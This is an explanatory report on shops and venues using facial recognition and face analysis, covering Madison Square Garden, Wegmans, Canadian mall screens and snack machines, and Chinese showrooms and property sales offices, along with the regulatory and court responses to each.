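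Cox found a document in the leak called "Facial Recognition Activists.docx", dated December 2022. It listed three critics of the Garden's system, with their backgrounds, contact details where available and things they had said. One entry included a screenshot of a tweet in which the writer asked which City Council members might propose a ban. To turn this file into a watchlist, the company would need only a photograph of each person. Cox also mentions a man whom the Garden may have turned away because he once made a shirt criticising Dolan.

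The company also disputes reporting by the magazine Wired on a leaked database with nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people in sport, politics and entertainment. It says the database is a customer relations tool unrelated to surveillance, and has sued Wired over the reporting, Kost writes. Wired stands by its story.

### Wegmans and its signs

In January 2026, shoppers at the Wegmans supermarkets in Manhattan and Brooklyn noticed signs about biometric data. Central Current reports that the signs said Wegmans "collects, retains, converts, stores or shares" information that may include "facial recognition, eye scans, voiceprints". But West Side Spirit's *Wegmans Is Using Facial ID Technology on NYC Customers* (2026) quotes the company as saying it does not collect retinal scans or voiceprints.

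The sign closely follows the wording of the city's law, which probably explains the contradiction. A list of everything a business might do satisfies lawyers but tells shoppers little about what this shop does, particularly about sharing. Wegmans told a local television station that it does not share the information with third parties, according to *Shoppers question biometric data collection at Brooklyn Wegmans* (Flaks, 2026).

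Wegmans says in a statement that it uses face recognition in "a small fraction" of its stores, only for security, and only to identify people "previously flagged for misconduct". It says it will not use the data for any other purpose. Misconduct could mean anything from assault to an argument at the till, and the company does not explain what evidence it needs before flagging someone, whereas Facewatch requires a witness statement.

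It is also unclear how long Wegmans keeps the faces of shoppers who don't match anyone on its watchlist. During an earlier pilot, managers said they would delete shoppers' data, according to WABC's *Signs at NYC Wegmans stores say biometric data kept to increase security* (2026). The new signs mention retention and storage, but their wording could apply whether Wegmans keeps only its watchlist or every face.

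Biometric Update's *US grocery store chain faces backlash over its use of facial recognition* describes shoppers' choice as submitting to a scan or walking away, so their entering the shop is weak evidence that they agree to be scanned.

Still, New Yorkers knew that Wegmans collected biometric data in their city because the city required a sign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not get the company, which has more than 100 stores, to say whether it did the same at eight stores around Philadelphia.

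Other local governments have since acted. *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (Next City, 2026) reports on a ban on private companies collecting biometric data in Erie County, in western New York. In September the legislature of nearby Monroe County, which includes Wegmans' home city of Rochester, voted unanimously to require stores to tell customers if they collect such data, according to *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use* (Fanelli, 2026).

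### The city's proposed ban

New York City now relies on signs, but a bill sponsored by Council member Shahana Hanif would ban shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public from using faces, irises, voices, fingerprints or gait to identify or verify customers. Businesses also could not sell or share the data, and customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. A companion bill by Pierina Sanchez would further restrict selling and sharing.

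Lane reports that by August 2026, 28 of the Council's 51 members had sponsored Hanif's bill, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration supported it. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had not endorsed it. Sanchez's bill had neither a majority nor the support of the city's consumer commissioner. The ban had not passed in November, when the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, renewed its call for one.

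Hanif's bill forbids the scan itself, so a company could not install face recognition for one purpose and later use it to identify lawyers. But the bill would also end the use of watchlists against violent repeat offenders, which Australia's tribunal accepted at Bunnings. A narrower law could allow security watchlists and forbid every other use, but someone would have to inspect the galleries that companies keep private.

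### Faces and prices

There is no public evidence that Wegmans or Madison Square Garden has used faces to set prices, though some shoppers fear that a shop will recognise them and charge them more. The best-known American examples of personalised pricing involve other data. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation of the retailer Target's app, which used the phone's location and showed prices for a television that differed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park.

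Many of the companies accused of such pricing deny it, and Wegmans' promise to use face data only for security would rule it out. If Wegmans broke that promise, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving customers.

Face-based pricing would also be awkward. The shop would need a gallery of ordinary customers' faces, with each face linked to a purchase history. It would also need a way to show each person a different price, since everyone in the aisle can read the same shelf label. A phone app or loyalty account already identifies the customer and can show a private price or discount, so most shops have little reason to use a camera for this. That could change if shops put individual offers on screens or at self-service checkouts.

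New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a business to tell customers, next to the price, if an algorithm has used their personal data to set it. The Act defines personal data as data that could reasonably be linked to a particular person, so it should include a face template attached to a customer's record. The Act has exceptions, and it does not prohibit personalised prices or apply to a price that is the same for everyone.

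Lawmakers have since moved from requiring disclosure to banning the practice. The state legislature approved a ban in June 2026, with some exceptions, and the City Council passed its own on 12 November. Kim reports that the city's bill covers prices based on personal data, including demographics, both online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction. It would probably apply to a screen that guessed a shopper's age from their face and raised the price, even if the software did not identify them.

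## Canadian malls and vending machines: estimating age and gender for marketing

Canadian regulators have twice rejected companies' common argument that using screens to estimate shoppers' age and gender is anonymous, collects no personal data and therefore needs no consent. One case involved map screens in shopping malls, and the other involved snack machines at a university. In the malls, the regulators also found millions of face templates that the owner said it had not known about.

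### The map screens in 12 malls

In the summer of 2018, Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of malls and offices, ran cameras in the touch-screen maps at 12 Canadian malls, including the Toronto Eaton Centre. It used them to estimate the number, ages and genders of visitors. The cameras sat behind protective glass at the edge of the screen, where few people would notice them. The software came from Mappedin, which makes indoor maps.

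Shoppers found out about the software by accident in July, when somebody posted a photograph on Reddit of a screen in a Calgary mall displaying program code, including the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". Cadillac Fairview turned the software off later that month. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated together and obtained data from a screen and Mappedin's server. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) describes what happened when someone stopped to look up a shop.

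The software detected each face, drew a box around it and held that part of the picture in memory for a few milliseconds. It gave the face a random tracking number to tell apart two people at the same screen. Someone who walked away and came back got a new number. The software used FaceNet, a Google design that produces similar templates for pictures of the same person, to turn the face into a template. It then overwrote the picture.

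Another program, Rude Carnie, estimated gender and age by giving a probability for male and female and for each of eight age groups: 0–2, 4–6, 8–12, 15–20, 25–32, 38–43, 48–53 and 60–100. It gave one visitor a 54% chance of being 38 to 43 and a 33% chance of being 48 to 53. The groups had gaps between them, so the program would have put a 35-year-old or a 55-year-old in a neighbouring group.

The software then sent Mappedin a record of the face that contained the estimates, the tracking number, the template, the time, and codes for the mall, screen and camera.

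### Five million templates

Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that it kept only anonymous age and gender data, but the database on Mappedin's server held 5,061,324 templates. The software made a separate record for each picture of a face it captured, so one shopper could have produced several. Global News' *Canada’s privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station* (2025) refers to five million shoppers, but the commissioners said the number of individuals was unknown.

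Mappedin could not explain why it had collected or kept the templates, and said that the person who wrote the code no longer worked there. The software needed a template only while someone was in front of the screen. Perhaps the programmer simply had the software send everything it produced to the server, and nobody checked.

The contract between the companies mentioned webcams but not the face software. The contract gave Cadillac Fairview rights over the data, so the commissioners held it responsible for what Mappedin collected on its behalf. Mappedin had taken the server out of service, but the investigators found that it was easy to restart and that all the data was still accessible. Mappedin had also kept 16 one-hour videos from tests in two Ontario malls, three of them with sound.

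The commissioners found no evidence that either company had used the templates to identify anybody, or had tried to.

### Whether the company collected anything

Canadian privacy law protects information about an "identifiable individual". Cadillac Fairview argued that its software worked in real time, kept no pictures and did not compare faces with a database of known people. The company said that it had collected no personal information because the software identified no one, and that the commissioners therefore had no authority to investigate.

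The company supported this with a report by an engineering professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who concluded that nobody could trace the stored age and gender estimates back to a customer. The company's lawyers had given him parts of the code and some correspondence, and his report did not cover everything in the database. It also mentioned FaceNet, which undermined the company's claim that the software had no face recognition capability.

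The commissioners found that a picture of a face is personal information, and that holding it in memory for even a few milliseconds counts as collecting it. (Australia's tribunal later took the same view of Bunnings' four milliseconds.) Making a template was a further collection, because a template is made from one person's face and helps distinguish that person from others. An estimate of age and gender would not be personal information by itself, since "male, about 40" describes millions of people. But Mappedin had stored each estimate with a template, a place and a time. In the commissioners' view, this combination went beyond a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person, which is the usual test in Canada.

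The finding about pictures means that even a system that immediately deletes everything except a running total has collected personal information.

Cadillac Fairview continued to disagree, saying in a statement that a shopper who came back into view would get "a new string of numbers" (Haynes, 2020, *Canada's Privacy Commissioner Takes Shopping Mall Operator To Task Over Video Analytics*). This is true but misleading. The tracking number would be new and random, but the new template would probably resemble the old one, because engineers train FaceNet to produce similar templates from images of the same face. Someone with a photograph of a shopper could make a template from it and search the database for similar ones and the places and times recorded with them.

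### The door sticker and the privacy policy

Cadillac Fairview also argued that it had obtained any consent it needed through its privacy policy. The commissioners replied that the company needed express consent because face templates are sensitive and people who consult a map in a mall do not expect it to scan their faces.

The sticker on the mall doors said that the premises were video recorded "for your safety and security" and gave no other purpose. It said that the full policy was available on the company's website or at the guest services desk. About 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy, a passage said that cameras might help in "predicting demographic information" about visitors, but it did not mention the map screens or templates. When investigators asked for the policy at the Toronto Eaton Centre's desk, the employee seemed confused and had no copy. On a second visit, after more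 prompting, the employee printed a different document, the company's privacy statement.

The commissioners suggested showing a message on the screen as soon as the software detected a face. People could then agree or refuse, and use the map either way. But the commissioners also said that consent had to come before the camera captured a face, and a message triggered by face detection would come too late for that. The company could instead show the message when someone touches the screen and turn on the camera only after they agree, though their consent would not cover a friend or child standing beside them.

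Cadillac Fairview deleted the data it did not need for legal purposes and trained its desk staff. The commissioners asked it to promise to get express consent if it used the software again. It refused, calling the request speculative, and promised only "adequate consent" in accordance with the law and the commissioners' guidelines. Since the company still maintained that the software collected no personal information, it might decide that adequate consent meant no consent. The commissioners criticised the refusal but treated the case as resolved.

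### Looking for two shoppers in the database

Shoppers sued over the same screens and asked to represent everyone affected in a class action, but a judge refused in May 2025. Her decision, *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Supreme Court of British Columbia, 2025), describes an experiment that tested whether anyone could find a particular person in the database.

Richard Zhang, a computer scientist whom Cadillac Fairview had hired as an expert, took 35 photographs of two of the plaintiffs. He used the company's software to make a template from each and looked for the closest one in the database, but every match was false. Joshua Cleaver had used the screens in Vancouver, but none of the 15 closest records for his photographs came from British Columbia. Curtis Kieres had visited the Calgary mall sometime between 9 and 12 July, but the closest records for his photographs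 dated from 13 and 21 July.

This is good evidence that someone with only a photograph could not reliably look a person up among all five million records, but it does not show that the database was anonymous in every situation. Zhang could not establish that either man was in the database, and if they were not, every match had to be false. Someone who knew roughly when and where a person had been would also have far fewer records to search. The plaintiffs' expert, Jason Frankovitz, found 1,503 records of men aged 38 to 53 in the Calgary mall over Kieres's four days. Zhang replied that even if only one record remained, nobody could confirm that it was the right man. That is a strong objection in a lawsuit, but someone trying to find out where a person has been may not need proof.

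Zhang also argued that the templates were not biometric, because they were not unique to one person. By that standard, hardly any face template would be biometric, since every recognition system makes some false matches. He was right that the commissioners were wrong to describe the template as the result of a series of measurements of the face. FaceNet does not measure the distance between a person's eyes or anything similar, though its templates can still help tell people apart.

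The judge called the data anonymous. However, she could not treat the commissioners' report as proof of its contents, and the plaintiffs' experts had relied on that report to explain how the software worked. That left her with only Zhang's evidence on whether the software had recorded faces and made biometric information from them.

On 21 August 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld her decision. Bennett Jones' *BC Court Of Appeal* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that there was "no basis in fact" for the claim that the company had recorded facial images or biometric information. The plaintiffs had also not challenged the judge's finding that a class action was not the best way to resolve the dispute. Justice Andrew Mayer wrote that no damage was apparent (Mach, *BCCA*, 2026).

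The regulators and the courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same database, but they relied on different evidence, and the courts never held a full trial. A shopper who wants compensation would now have to sue individually over a harm that is hard to prove.

### The snack machines at Waterloo

In February 2024 a snack machine at the University of Waterloo displayed an error message naming the program "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". Students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose office ruled against the university in June 2025. The university had named the wrong software supplier, so the office issued a revised decision in August, *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), with the same findings.

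The 29 machines on campus counted people who passed by, looked at them or used them, and also estimated age and gender. When somebody bought a snack, the machine recorded the time, the item and the estimates, and sent them to a cloud service run by the manufacturer, Invenda. The university said the software could estimate a buyer's age and gender in at most 80% of sales, with a confidence level of 60–80%.

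The university argued that the machines' optical sensor had too low a resolution to count as a camera. Its resolution was either 640 by 480 or 1280 by 720 pixels. John Gayle, the investigator, cited research suggesting that a face only 20 pixels wide may be identifiable. That is one thirty-second of the width of the smaller picture, and people buying snacks stand close to the machine. The technical documents also included a sample picture with a clearly recognisable face.

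Gayle found no evidence that the suppliers had kept or used personal information from the machines' software after the first brief capture. This is much closer to what the industry promises than what happened in the malls was.

Matching the age and gender records to payment records may have been easier than the university thought. The university said nobody could do this because separate software handled payments, but by its own account, both kinds of record included a time and went to Invenda's cloud service.

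Gayle still found that the university had broken the law. Ontario's privacy law for public bodies covers the collection of information even if nobody records it, so collection lasting a few milliseconds counted. The law allows a public body to collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, if the information is for law enforcement, or if it is necessary for a lawful activity. A machine can sell snacks without knowing buyers' ages, even if that information might help a vendor decide what to stock. A sign on the machines would not have fixed this, because the university had no legal authority to collect the information.

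### Why the university was responsible

The university said it had not known about the face software and had never asked for it. Its contract was with Adaria Vending Services, which got the machines from the confectionery company Mars. Mars had hired Invenda to make them, and Invenda had installed face software from another company. Adaria apparently did not know about the software either.

Gayle decided that the university was nevertheless responsible for personal information that vendors collected on campus on its behalf. The contract had suitable clauses on privacy and security, and gave the university ownership of any personal information. But the university had not found out what it was getting. Adaria had offered new "intelligent" machines in its proposal and enclosed a brochure that listed "High Traffic/Dwell Time" as a requirement, meaning many people walking past or lingering. Gayle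 thought the university should have asked questions about this.

The university's questionnaire for assessing such risks asked about technology with surveillance capabilities, but the university did not use it because staff expected the machines to collect only payment data. The university disabled the software in February 2024, removed the machines in March, and later agreed to assess similar purchases more carefully.

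### What an advertiser receives

The snack machines used a standard type of audience-measurement software that companies also use with advertising screens. Websites can count how often they show an advertisement and how many people click on it, but a screen in a shop needs a camera or another sensor to detect whether anyone is there.

A camera lets the screen's owner estimate how many people passed, how many looked and for how long, and their ages and genders. The owner can use these figures to sell advertising time or show an advertiser what audience a campaign reached. The suppliers say the results are totals and contain no information on individuals.

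Quividi, a Paris company, says its software is not face recognition, creates no biometric identifiers and stores no images (Berkovich, 2025, *Canada Opens Privacy Probe Into DooH Screens Near Toronto's Union Station*). Haynes quotes a similar promise from AdMobilize that its figures are "100% anonymous and aggregated". These are the companies' own descriptions. Cadillac Fairview also described its system as anonymous, but it was wrong about what its supplier had stored.

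Such totals can also be too high, because a system that doesn't recognise returning visitors counts them again on each visit. A thousand "viewers" may therefore be far fewer than a thousand people. Giving advertisers more accurate figures would require storing templates, which suppliers promise not to keep.

Cadillac Fairview also counted shoppers without cameras, by detecting their phones over Wi-Fi. This method can show a mall owner which areas are busy, but it cannot estimate a shopper's age. Cadillac Fairview's supplier replaced each phone's identifier with a scrambled code and located the phone only to a zone containing several shops. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners decided that the resulting data was not personal information, because there was no serious possibility of linking it to the phone's owner.

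### The signage industry's objection

Haynes, who writes for the digital signage publication Sixteen:Nine, accused the commissioners in the Cadillac Fairview case of confusing face detection with face recognition. He ridiculed the idea that the five million records could identify anyone, calling them "a bunch of 1s and 0s".

The distinction is real, and Haynes was right that nobody had compared the mall's visitors with a database of known people. But besides detecting faces, the software used a network designed for recognition and stored the templates someone would need to run a search later. Being made of ones and zeros does not make these records anonymous, since digital photographs are too. Zhang's experiment supports Haynes's side better, because it suggests that a search of the whole database would have worked badly.

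The objection fits the Waterloo machines better. Gayle found no stored templates, and the misleading word "FacialRecognition" came from Invenda's own program. But he did not confuse the two technologies either. He called the software face detection throughout and still found that it had collected personal information, because the camera had taken identifiable pictures. The industry therefore still has to explain why taking such pictures was lawful, even when it is right about the technology.

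The mall case gives a strong reason to treat even a picture that disappears in milliseconds as collection. Cadillac Fairview had said that the commissioners could not investigate because it collected no personal information. If they had accepted this, they might never have examined the server or found the templates. One could object that such a brief picture harms nobody, and that treating it as collection gives companies less reason to delete quickly, but a regulator can still ask less of a company that really does delete everything.

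A reader commented under Haynes's article that any system with a connected camera can store video, and that installers typically use this capability for setup and troubleshooting. The 16 hours of test recordings from the Ontario malls are an example.

### Billboards near Union Station

In November 2025 a Reddit post drew attention to advertising screens with cameras near Toronto's Union Station. Their owner, Cineplex Digital Media, said the software only detected people and estimated their age and gender, did so within milliseconds, and stored no images or personal data. Global News reported in December that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had opened an investigation after receiving complaints. Charles Finlay, a cybersecurity specialist at Toronto Metropolitan University, said the public had to take "a leap of faith" and trust the company about what happened to the data.

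According to Berkovich, the company said it had previously sought guidance from the commissioner's office. It also said it kept only aggregated data and did not track people from one encounter to the next. Dufresne does not appear to have published a decision yet.

If the company's description is accurate, these screens resemble the Waterloo machines more than the mall maps. Under the commissioners' 2020 reasoning, taking each brief picture would still count as collecting personal information, so the company would need some form of consent. Whether it would need express consent is less clear. The commissioners' guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the collection. The company has a stronger argument that the information is not sensitive if the system creates no templates. The disclaimer shown in the Reddit post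 might help people expect the collection, but they may be in front of the camera before they are close enough to read it.

A newer decision about a supermarket loyalty scheme may affect what the company can keep. Carters' *Privacy Update* reports that in March 2026 the federal commissioner told the grocery company Loblaw to prove that customer data it had kept was anonymous, or delete it. The law firm Reed Smith explains that data is anonymous only if there is no serious possibility of identifying someone from it, alone or combined with other available information. A billboard owner that keeps only hourly totals should pass this test. A separate record for each face, with an exact time and place, would be harder to defend as anonymous, even without a template, because footage from a nearby security camera might show who was standing there.

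## Kohler shops and property sales offices in China: recognising returning customers

Some Chinese shops used systems that kept each visitor's tracking number and looked for the same face on later visits, including at other branches. The map screens in Canadian malls, by contrast, gave a new number to a shopper who walked away and came back. On 15 March 2021 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported on such a system at Kohler, an American maker of bathroom fittings, in its annual consumer rights programme. The programme also named BMW dealers and the Italian fashion brand Max Mara. A few months earlier, newspapers had found property developers using similar systems to decide whether an estate agent had earned a commission.

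### One code in every showroom

When a customer walked into a Kohler showroom, a camera captured their face and the software gave it a code. If the customer later went to another showroom, the software could find the same code, so staff could see that they had been shopping around. The broadcaster CCTV found the cameras in three Kohler outlets in Shanghai, where customers did not know about them, according to SHINE's *City shops using face recognition cameras*. During one reporter's visit, the system captured his face three times within two minutes and gave it the same code each time. It also displayed estimates of visitors' age, nationality and mood, such as whether they were calm. These were guesses of the kind the Canadian screens made, and a person's face does not show their nationality.

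A Kohler employee told CCTV that the codes let any outlet prepare before it received a customer who had visited other outlets and gave them a quote. A salesperson quoting for a whole bathroom can vary the price between customers more easily than a supermarket with shelf labels can. People's Daily's *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), an article on China's new face recognition rules, describes an unnamed home improvement company that knew which of its shops a customer had visited, how often, and how they had bargained. The description closely matches the Kohler broadcast. Neither account shows that anyone paid more as a result, though knowing how a customer bargained last time gives a seller an advantage.

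TechNode (2021) reported that, according to CCTV, more than 20 brands had installed face recognition in their shops. A manager at the company that supplied Kohler said all of Kohler's Chinese outlets had the cameras.

### What the companies replied

Kohler apologised and had the cameras removed, but denied most of the story. It said it had used the system only to count customers and "did not save, analyse or transfer the collected data", according to Reuters' *Kohler, Ford, Infiniti in spotlight on China consumer rights show*.

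The reporter's three captures under one code do not disprove this, because even a system that only counts people has to recognise repeat captures, or it would count one person captured three times in two minutes as three customers. The stronger evidence against Kohler comes from its own employee, who described recognising customers from other branches. That requires the system to save data about each face and make it available to other branches. Reuters also describes an employee saying on camera that the system helped the company target its sales efforts. Perhaps Kohler's head office wanted only the count and the shops used the system's other functions, but the company did not say so.

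An unnamed woman who answered the telephone at Max Mara's Chinese headquarters said that the system measured the flow of customers and that the data disappeared every night, according to Associated Press' *China state TV raps Kohler, BMW for using facial recognition* (2021). If the nightly deletion included the templates, the system could recognise someone who came back the same afternoon but not the following week. She also said that the company would not collect anyone's facial information, which is hard to reconcile with a system that has to capture faces before it can delete anything.

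BMW did not dispute that the cameras recognised people. It said that the dealers were Chinese-owned, that it did not control them, and that it constantly advised them to follow the law.

These replies and CCTV's undercover interviews are the main public evidence. Outsiders would have needed to examine the suppliers' servers to settle the matter, as Canada's privacy commissioners did with the mall screens.

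### A supplier with 100 million face records

The company that supplied Kohler, Suzhou Wandianzhang, also had cameras in a Max Mara shop in Shanghai. A Wandianzhang manager told CCTV that the company had collected more than 100 million pieces of face data. Wang (2021), in *Consumer gala exposes privacy violators*, gives the figure as "hundreds of millions" for Suzhou Ovopark, apparently the same company under its English name.

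One person may account for several pieces of face data. If the system saved a record at every capture, the CCTV reporter alone added three in two minutes. But the figure suggests that the supplier, and not just each shop, had access to the faces. A supplier with that access could tell Max Mara that one of its customers had just visited a Kohler shop. However, the broadcast described recognition between Kohler's own branches, and there is no public evidence that the supplier matched customers across brands.

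Another manager at the supplier, surnamed Chen, said that the system recognised 95% of people without masks and 80–85% of people with them. If he meant the share of returning customers whom the system found, it would miss one in 20 of those without masks. The figure doesn't measure how often the system gives a new customer somebody else's code, a mistake that becomes more likely as the gallery grows. If a chain had a million past visitors on file and the system made one false match per million comparisons, about 63% of new customers would match somebody already there. At one false match per billion comparisons, the share would fall to 0.1%, but it would rise to about 10% if the supplier searched 100 million templates at once. Keeping each brand's gallery separate therefore makes the system more accurate as well as less intrusive.

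A salesperson would rarely notice such a mistake. The customer would simply get a quote based on a stranger's visits.

### Labels for journalists, and rewards for regulars

SHINE reports that a manager at a third supplier, Yaliang Business Intelligence Technology of Guangzhou, said a shop could tag customers and blacklist "special groups" such as competitors, whistleblowers and reporters, so that staff would know when one of them came in. The shop would then be using a marketing system as a watchlist, much as Madison Square Garden used a security watchlist against lawyers. The manager was describing what the product could do, and CCTV did not name a shop that had blacklisted a journalist.

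Wang describes a promotional video in which Ovopark claimed that its camera product could find a customer's past purchases and shopping preferences. This is technically possible, but the video doesn't prove that any shop had done it.

Outside China, vendors have long promoted face recognition as a way to greet good customers, but there is much less public evidence of shops using it this way. Roberts (2015), in *Walmart’s Use of Sci-fi Tech To Spot Shoplifters Raises Privacy Questions*, wrote that some American stores were exploring ways to identify and reward loyal customers, but he did not name any. He also mentioned Facedeals, a website that offered discounts at local businesses to people who provided a face scan. Unlike Kohler's customers, people who signed up would have chosen to take part. Roberts did not say how many people or businesses used it.

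He could document one use, Walmart's test of a system for detecting shoplifters. Walmart ran it in several states for a few months, then dropped it because the return did not justify the cost. The vendor FaceFirst claimed an accuracy of 98% to 100%, while a source familiar with large retailers' experiments said the retailers had found the technology "not ready for prime time". The software has improved enormously since then, so poor accuracy is no longer a good reason to doubt that a shop could greet its regulars this way, though the improvement is not evidence of how many shops do.

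### Who brought the buyer?

Chinese property developers had a more specific use for recognising returning visitors. A developer often sells new flats through its own sales office and also pays outside agents to bring in buyers. It does not want to pay an agent for a buyer who had already visited without one, and face recognition is a convenient way to check for earlier visits.

Suppose a woman walks into a sales office in May, looks at a flat priced at 2 million yuan and leaves without giving her name. The camera stores her face. In June an agent offers to get her a better price if she lets him register her as his new client. The developer pays agents 3%, or 60,000 yuan, and he promises to pass 20,000 of this on to her. They visit the office together and she buys the flat. (The sums are invented, but the arrangement follows the one that an employee of the developer Sino-Ocean described in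 CGTN's *China's home buyers find their moment of facial recognition reckoning*.)

Before paying, the developer searches its stored faces and finds the visit in May. It now treats her as its own customer and keeps the 60,000 yuan, so the agent has no commission from which to pay her the 20,000. In some projects, the developer itself offers the discount through agents when flats are selling badly. Feng explains in *Increasing use of facial recognition technology in China faces backlash* that an earlier visit cancels that discount too. Either way, the buyer can lose money because she looked at the flat before speaking to an agent, without knowing that a camera had recorded her.

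The Sino-Ocean employee, who did not want to be named, said the purpose was "not to target consumers" but to deal with conflicts between developers and brokers. Some agents were claiming credit for customers they had not found, but an earlier visit does not establish who made the sale. If the woman had given up on the flat in May and came back only because of the agent's offer, he did bring in the buyer, and the developer benefits from his work without paying him.

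He Yuan, a law professor in Shanghai, told CGTN that the developers had not shown why they needed face data when they already registered buyers by their real names, or that face recognition was the least intrusive method. Developers presumably wanted cameras because a register would miss earlier visits by people who had refused to give their names. They could instead have asked visitors to sign in, or accepted that they would sometimes pay a commission they did not owe.

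Mistakes are more likely to be discovered at the property sales offices than at Kohler, because an agent who loses 60,000 yuan has good reason to demand to see the earlier picture. The buyer has less chance to object if nobody tells her why she lost the discount.

Sales offices can also use buyers' faces for marketing. CGTN quotes the chief executive of Ming Yuanyun, which supplied face recognition software to more than 6,000 sales offices, as saying that they could link buyers' faces to personal data. With enough data, the software could build a profile showing, for example, how many bedrooms a buyer wanted and whether they had children, and the developer could tailor its offers to that profile. He Yuan, the law professor, warned that this might amount to price discrimination. Settling a commission requires a buyer's face image only until the sale is complete, but Sixth Tone's *Real Estate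 Firms Secretly Collecting Client Data Via Facial Recognition* cites a Shanghai salesperson who said his office kept face images permanently and video for only six months.

### The man in the helmet, and the first fines

The public learned about these systems in November 2020 from a video of a man viewing homes in Jinan in a motorcycle helmet, supposedly to hide his face from the sales office's cameras. TechNode later reported that the video was staged, though many news reports had treated it as genuine. Sales offices were in fact using face recognition, and the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily found few signs telling visitors about the cameras.

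Authorities in Nanjing ordered sales offices to remove face recognition systems that same month, an order that TechNode calls the first action of its kind in China. Tianjin's regulations, as written, went further. From January 2021, they prohibited companies, public institutions and trade associations from collecting facial and other biometric data.

In 2021 the market regulator in Ningbo fined local subsidiaries of three large developers, China Poly, Sunac and Greenland, 250,000 yuan each (about $38,500). Feng reports that they had used face recognition on visitors without their consent, to check whether they were an agency's clients, and that this broke the consumer protection law. At the commission in the example above, a developer would recover the fine by refusing to pay five agents.

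### The national rules of June 2025

China's Civil Code, which required consent for processing personal information, had been in force for less than three months when CCTV broadcast its report. The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, set more detailed rules for facial recognition from 1 June 2025.

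Under the rules, a company needs a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity" to process faces, and must choose the method that affects people least. It has to assess the privacy risks beforehand and tell people clearly who is processing their faces, why, how and for how long. If the company relies on consent, people must give that consent separately and voluntarily, and be able to withdraw it easily. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. A company may not pressure people into verifying their identity by face on the grounds that this improves its service.

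Face recognition cannot be the only way to verify who somebody is if another method would achieve the same purpose. This rule helps a person at a gate or a till, but it would do little for a Kohler customer, who was not trying to prove their identity to anyone.

The rules on cameras and storage matter more for a shop. Face recognition equipment in a public place must be necessary for public security, and the operator must put up clear signs. Recognising a returning customer has nothing to do with public security. Face data must also stay on the device that captured it, unless a law provides otherwise or the person has separately agreed to have it sent over the internet. This makes it hard for a chain to recognise customers across its branches, because each branch needs the face templates captured at the others.

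China's wider privacy law leaves some room for marketing. Article 26 lets a company use faces from public-place cameras for other purposes if people separately consent, according to HexCode's legal commentary *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026). A shop with a justified security system might therefore ask loyalty scheme members for permission to recognise them, though it would still have to show that this was necessary.

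A company that stores the faces of 100,000 people, however many pictures it has of each, must register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days and submit its risk assessment. This duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the faces, which may be the shop rather than its supplier. If so, a supplier serving 50 chains with 90,000 faces each could hold 4.5 million faces without any of the chains having to register.

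The rules also exempt research and algorithm training, and the English translation's editors call this exemption a loophole. A supplier might use it to justify keeping shoppers' face data to improve its software. But the exemption applies only to the 2025 rules, so the supplier would still have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law.

The 2025 rules set no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. Serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue, according to Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026). The 50 million yuan figure is 200 times what each of the Ningbo developers paid.

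### Enforcement in 2026

On 2 April 2026 three national authorities announced a campaign against the misuse of personal information. It focused on apps, advertising, education, transport, healthcare and finance, according to China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026). Shops were not a target sector, but Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) lists unnecessary reliance on face recognition among the campaign's targets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that the authorities had penalised more than 400 apps and software kits by August, but gives no figure for cameras in shops.

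The clearest marketing case came in September and concerned the same practice that Nanjing had tried to stop almost six years earlier. A property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten capture devices on its premises and collected over 5,000 customer face records, which it used to identify customers and match them with agents. According to the regulator's summary in Beijing News' *国家网信办发布近期网络安全、数据安全、个人信息保护等领域执法典型案例* (2026), the company had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent. The local regulator warned and fined the company, but the summary does not give the amount of the fine or the company's full name.

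HexCode calls this the first published case he has seen that directly involves the law's restriction on cameras in public places, and advises retailers and luxury brands to take it seriously. He may be reading too much into the case, because the summary mentions only the missing notice and consent. We cannot tell from it whether the company could have kept its cameras if every customer had agreed.

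Two days later the police published a case from Gansu province, where an amusement park's lockers and entrance gates worked only by face recognition. The park had not told visitors what data it was collecting and did not have a sufficient need to collect it, according to CCTV News' *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). The police penalised the park and supervised the destruction of the face data.

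A court case that became an official reference the same month concerns how a business can obtain consent. The company managing a Chongqing housing estate had announced that residents would enter by face recognition, heard no objections and argued that this meant everybody had agreed. Guo (2026) reports in *小区强制“刷脸”进门，业主将物业告上法庭！* that the court rejected this argument. It ordered the company to delete the face and identity card data of the resident who had sued, and to give him another way in. A shop that puts up a sign and assumes that everyone who walks past it consents would be relying on much the same argument, with even less reason to think that people had read the notice.

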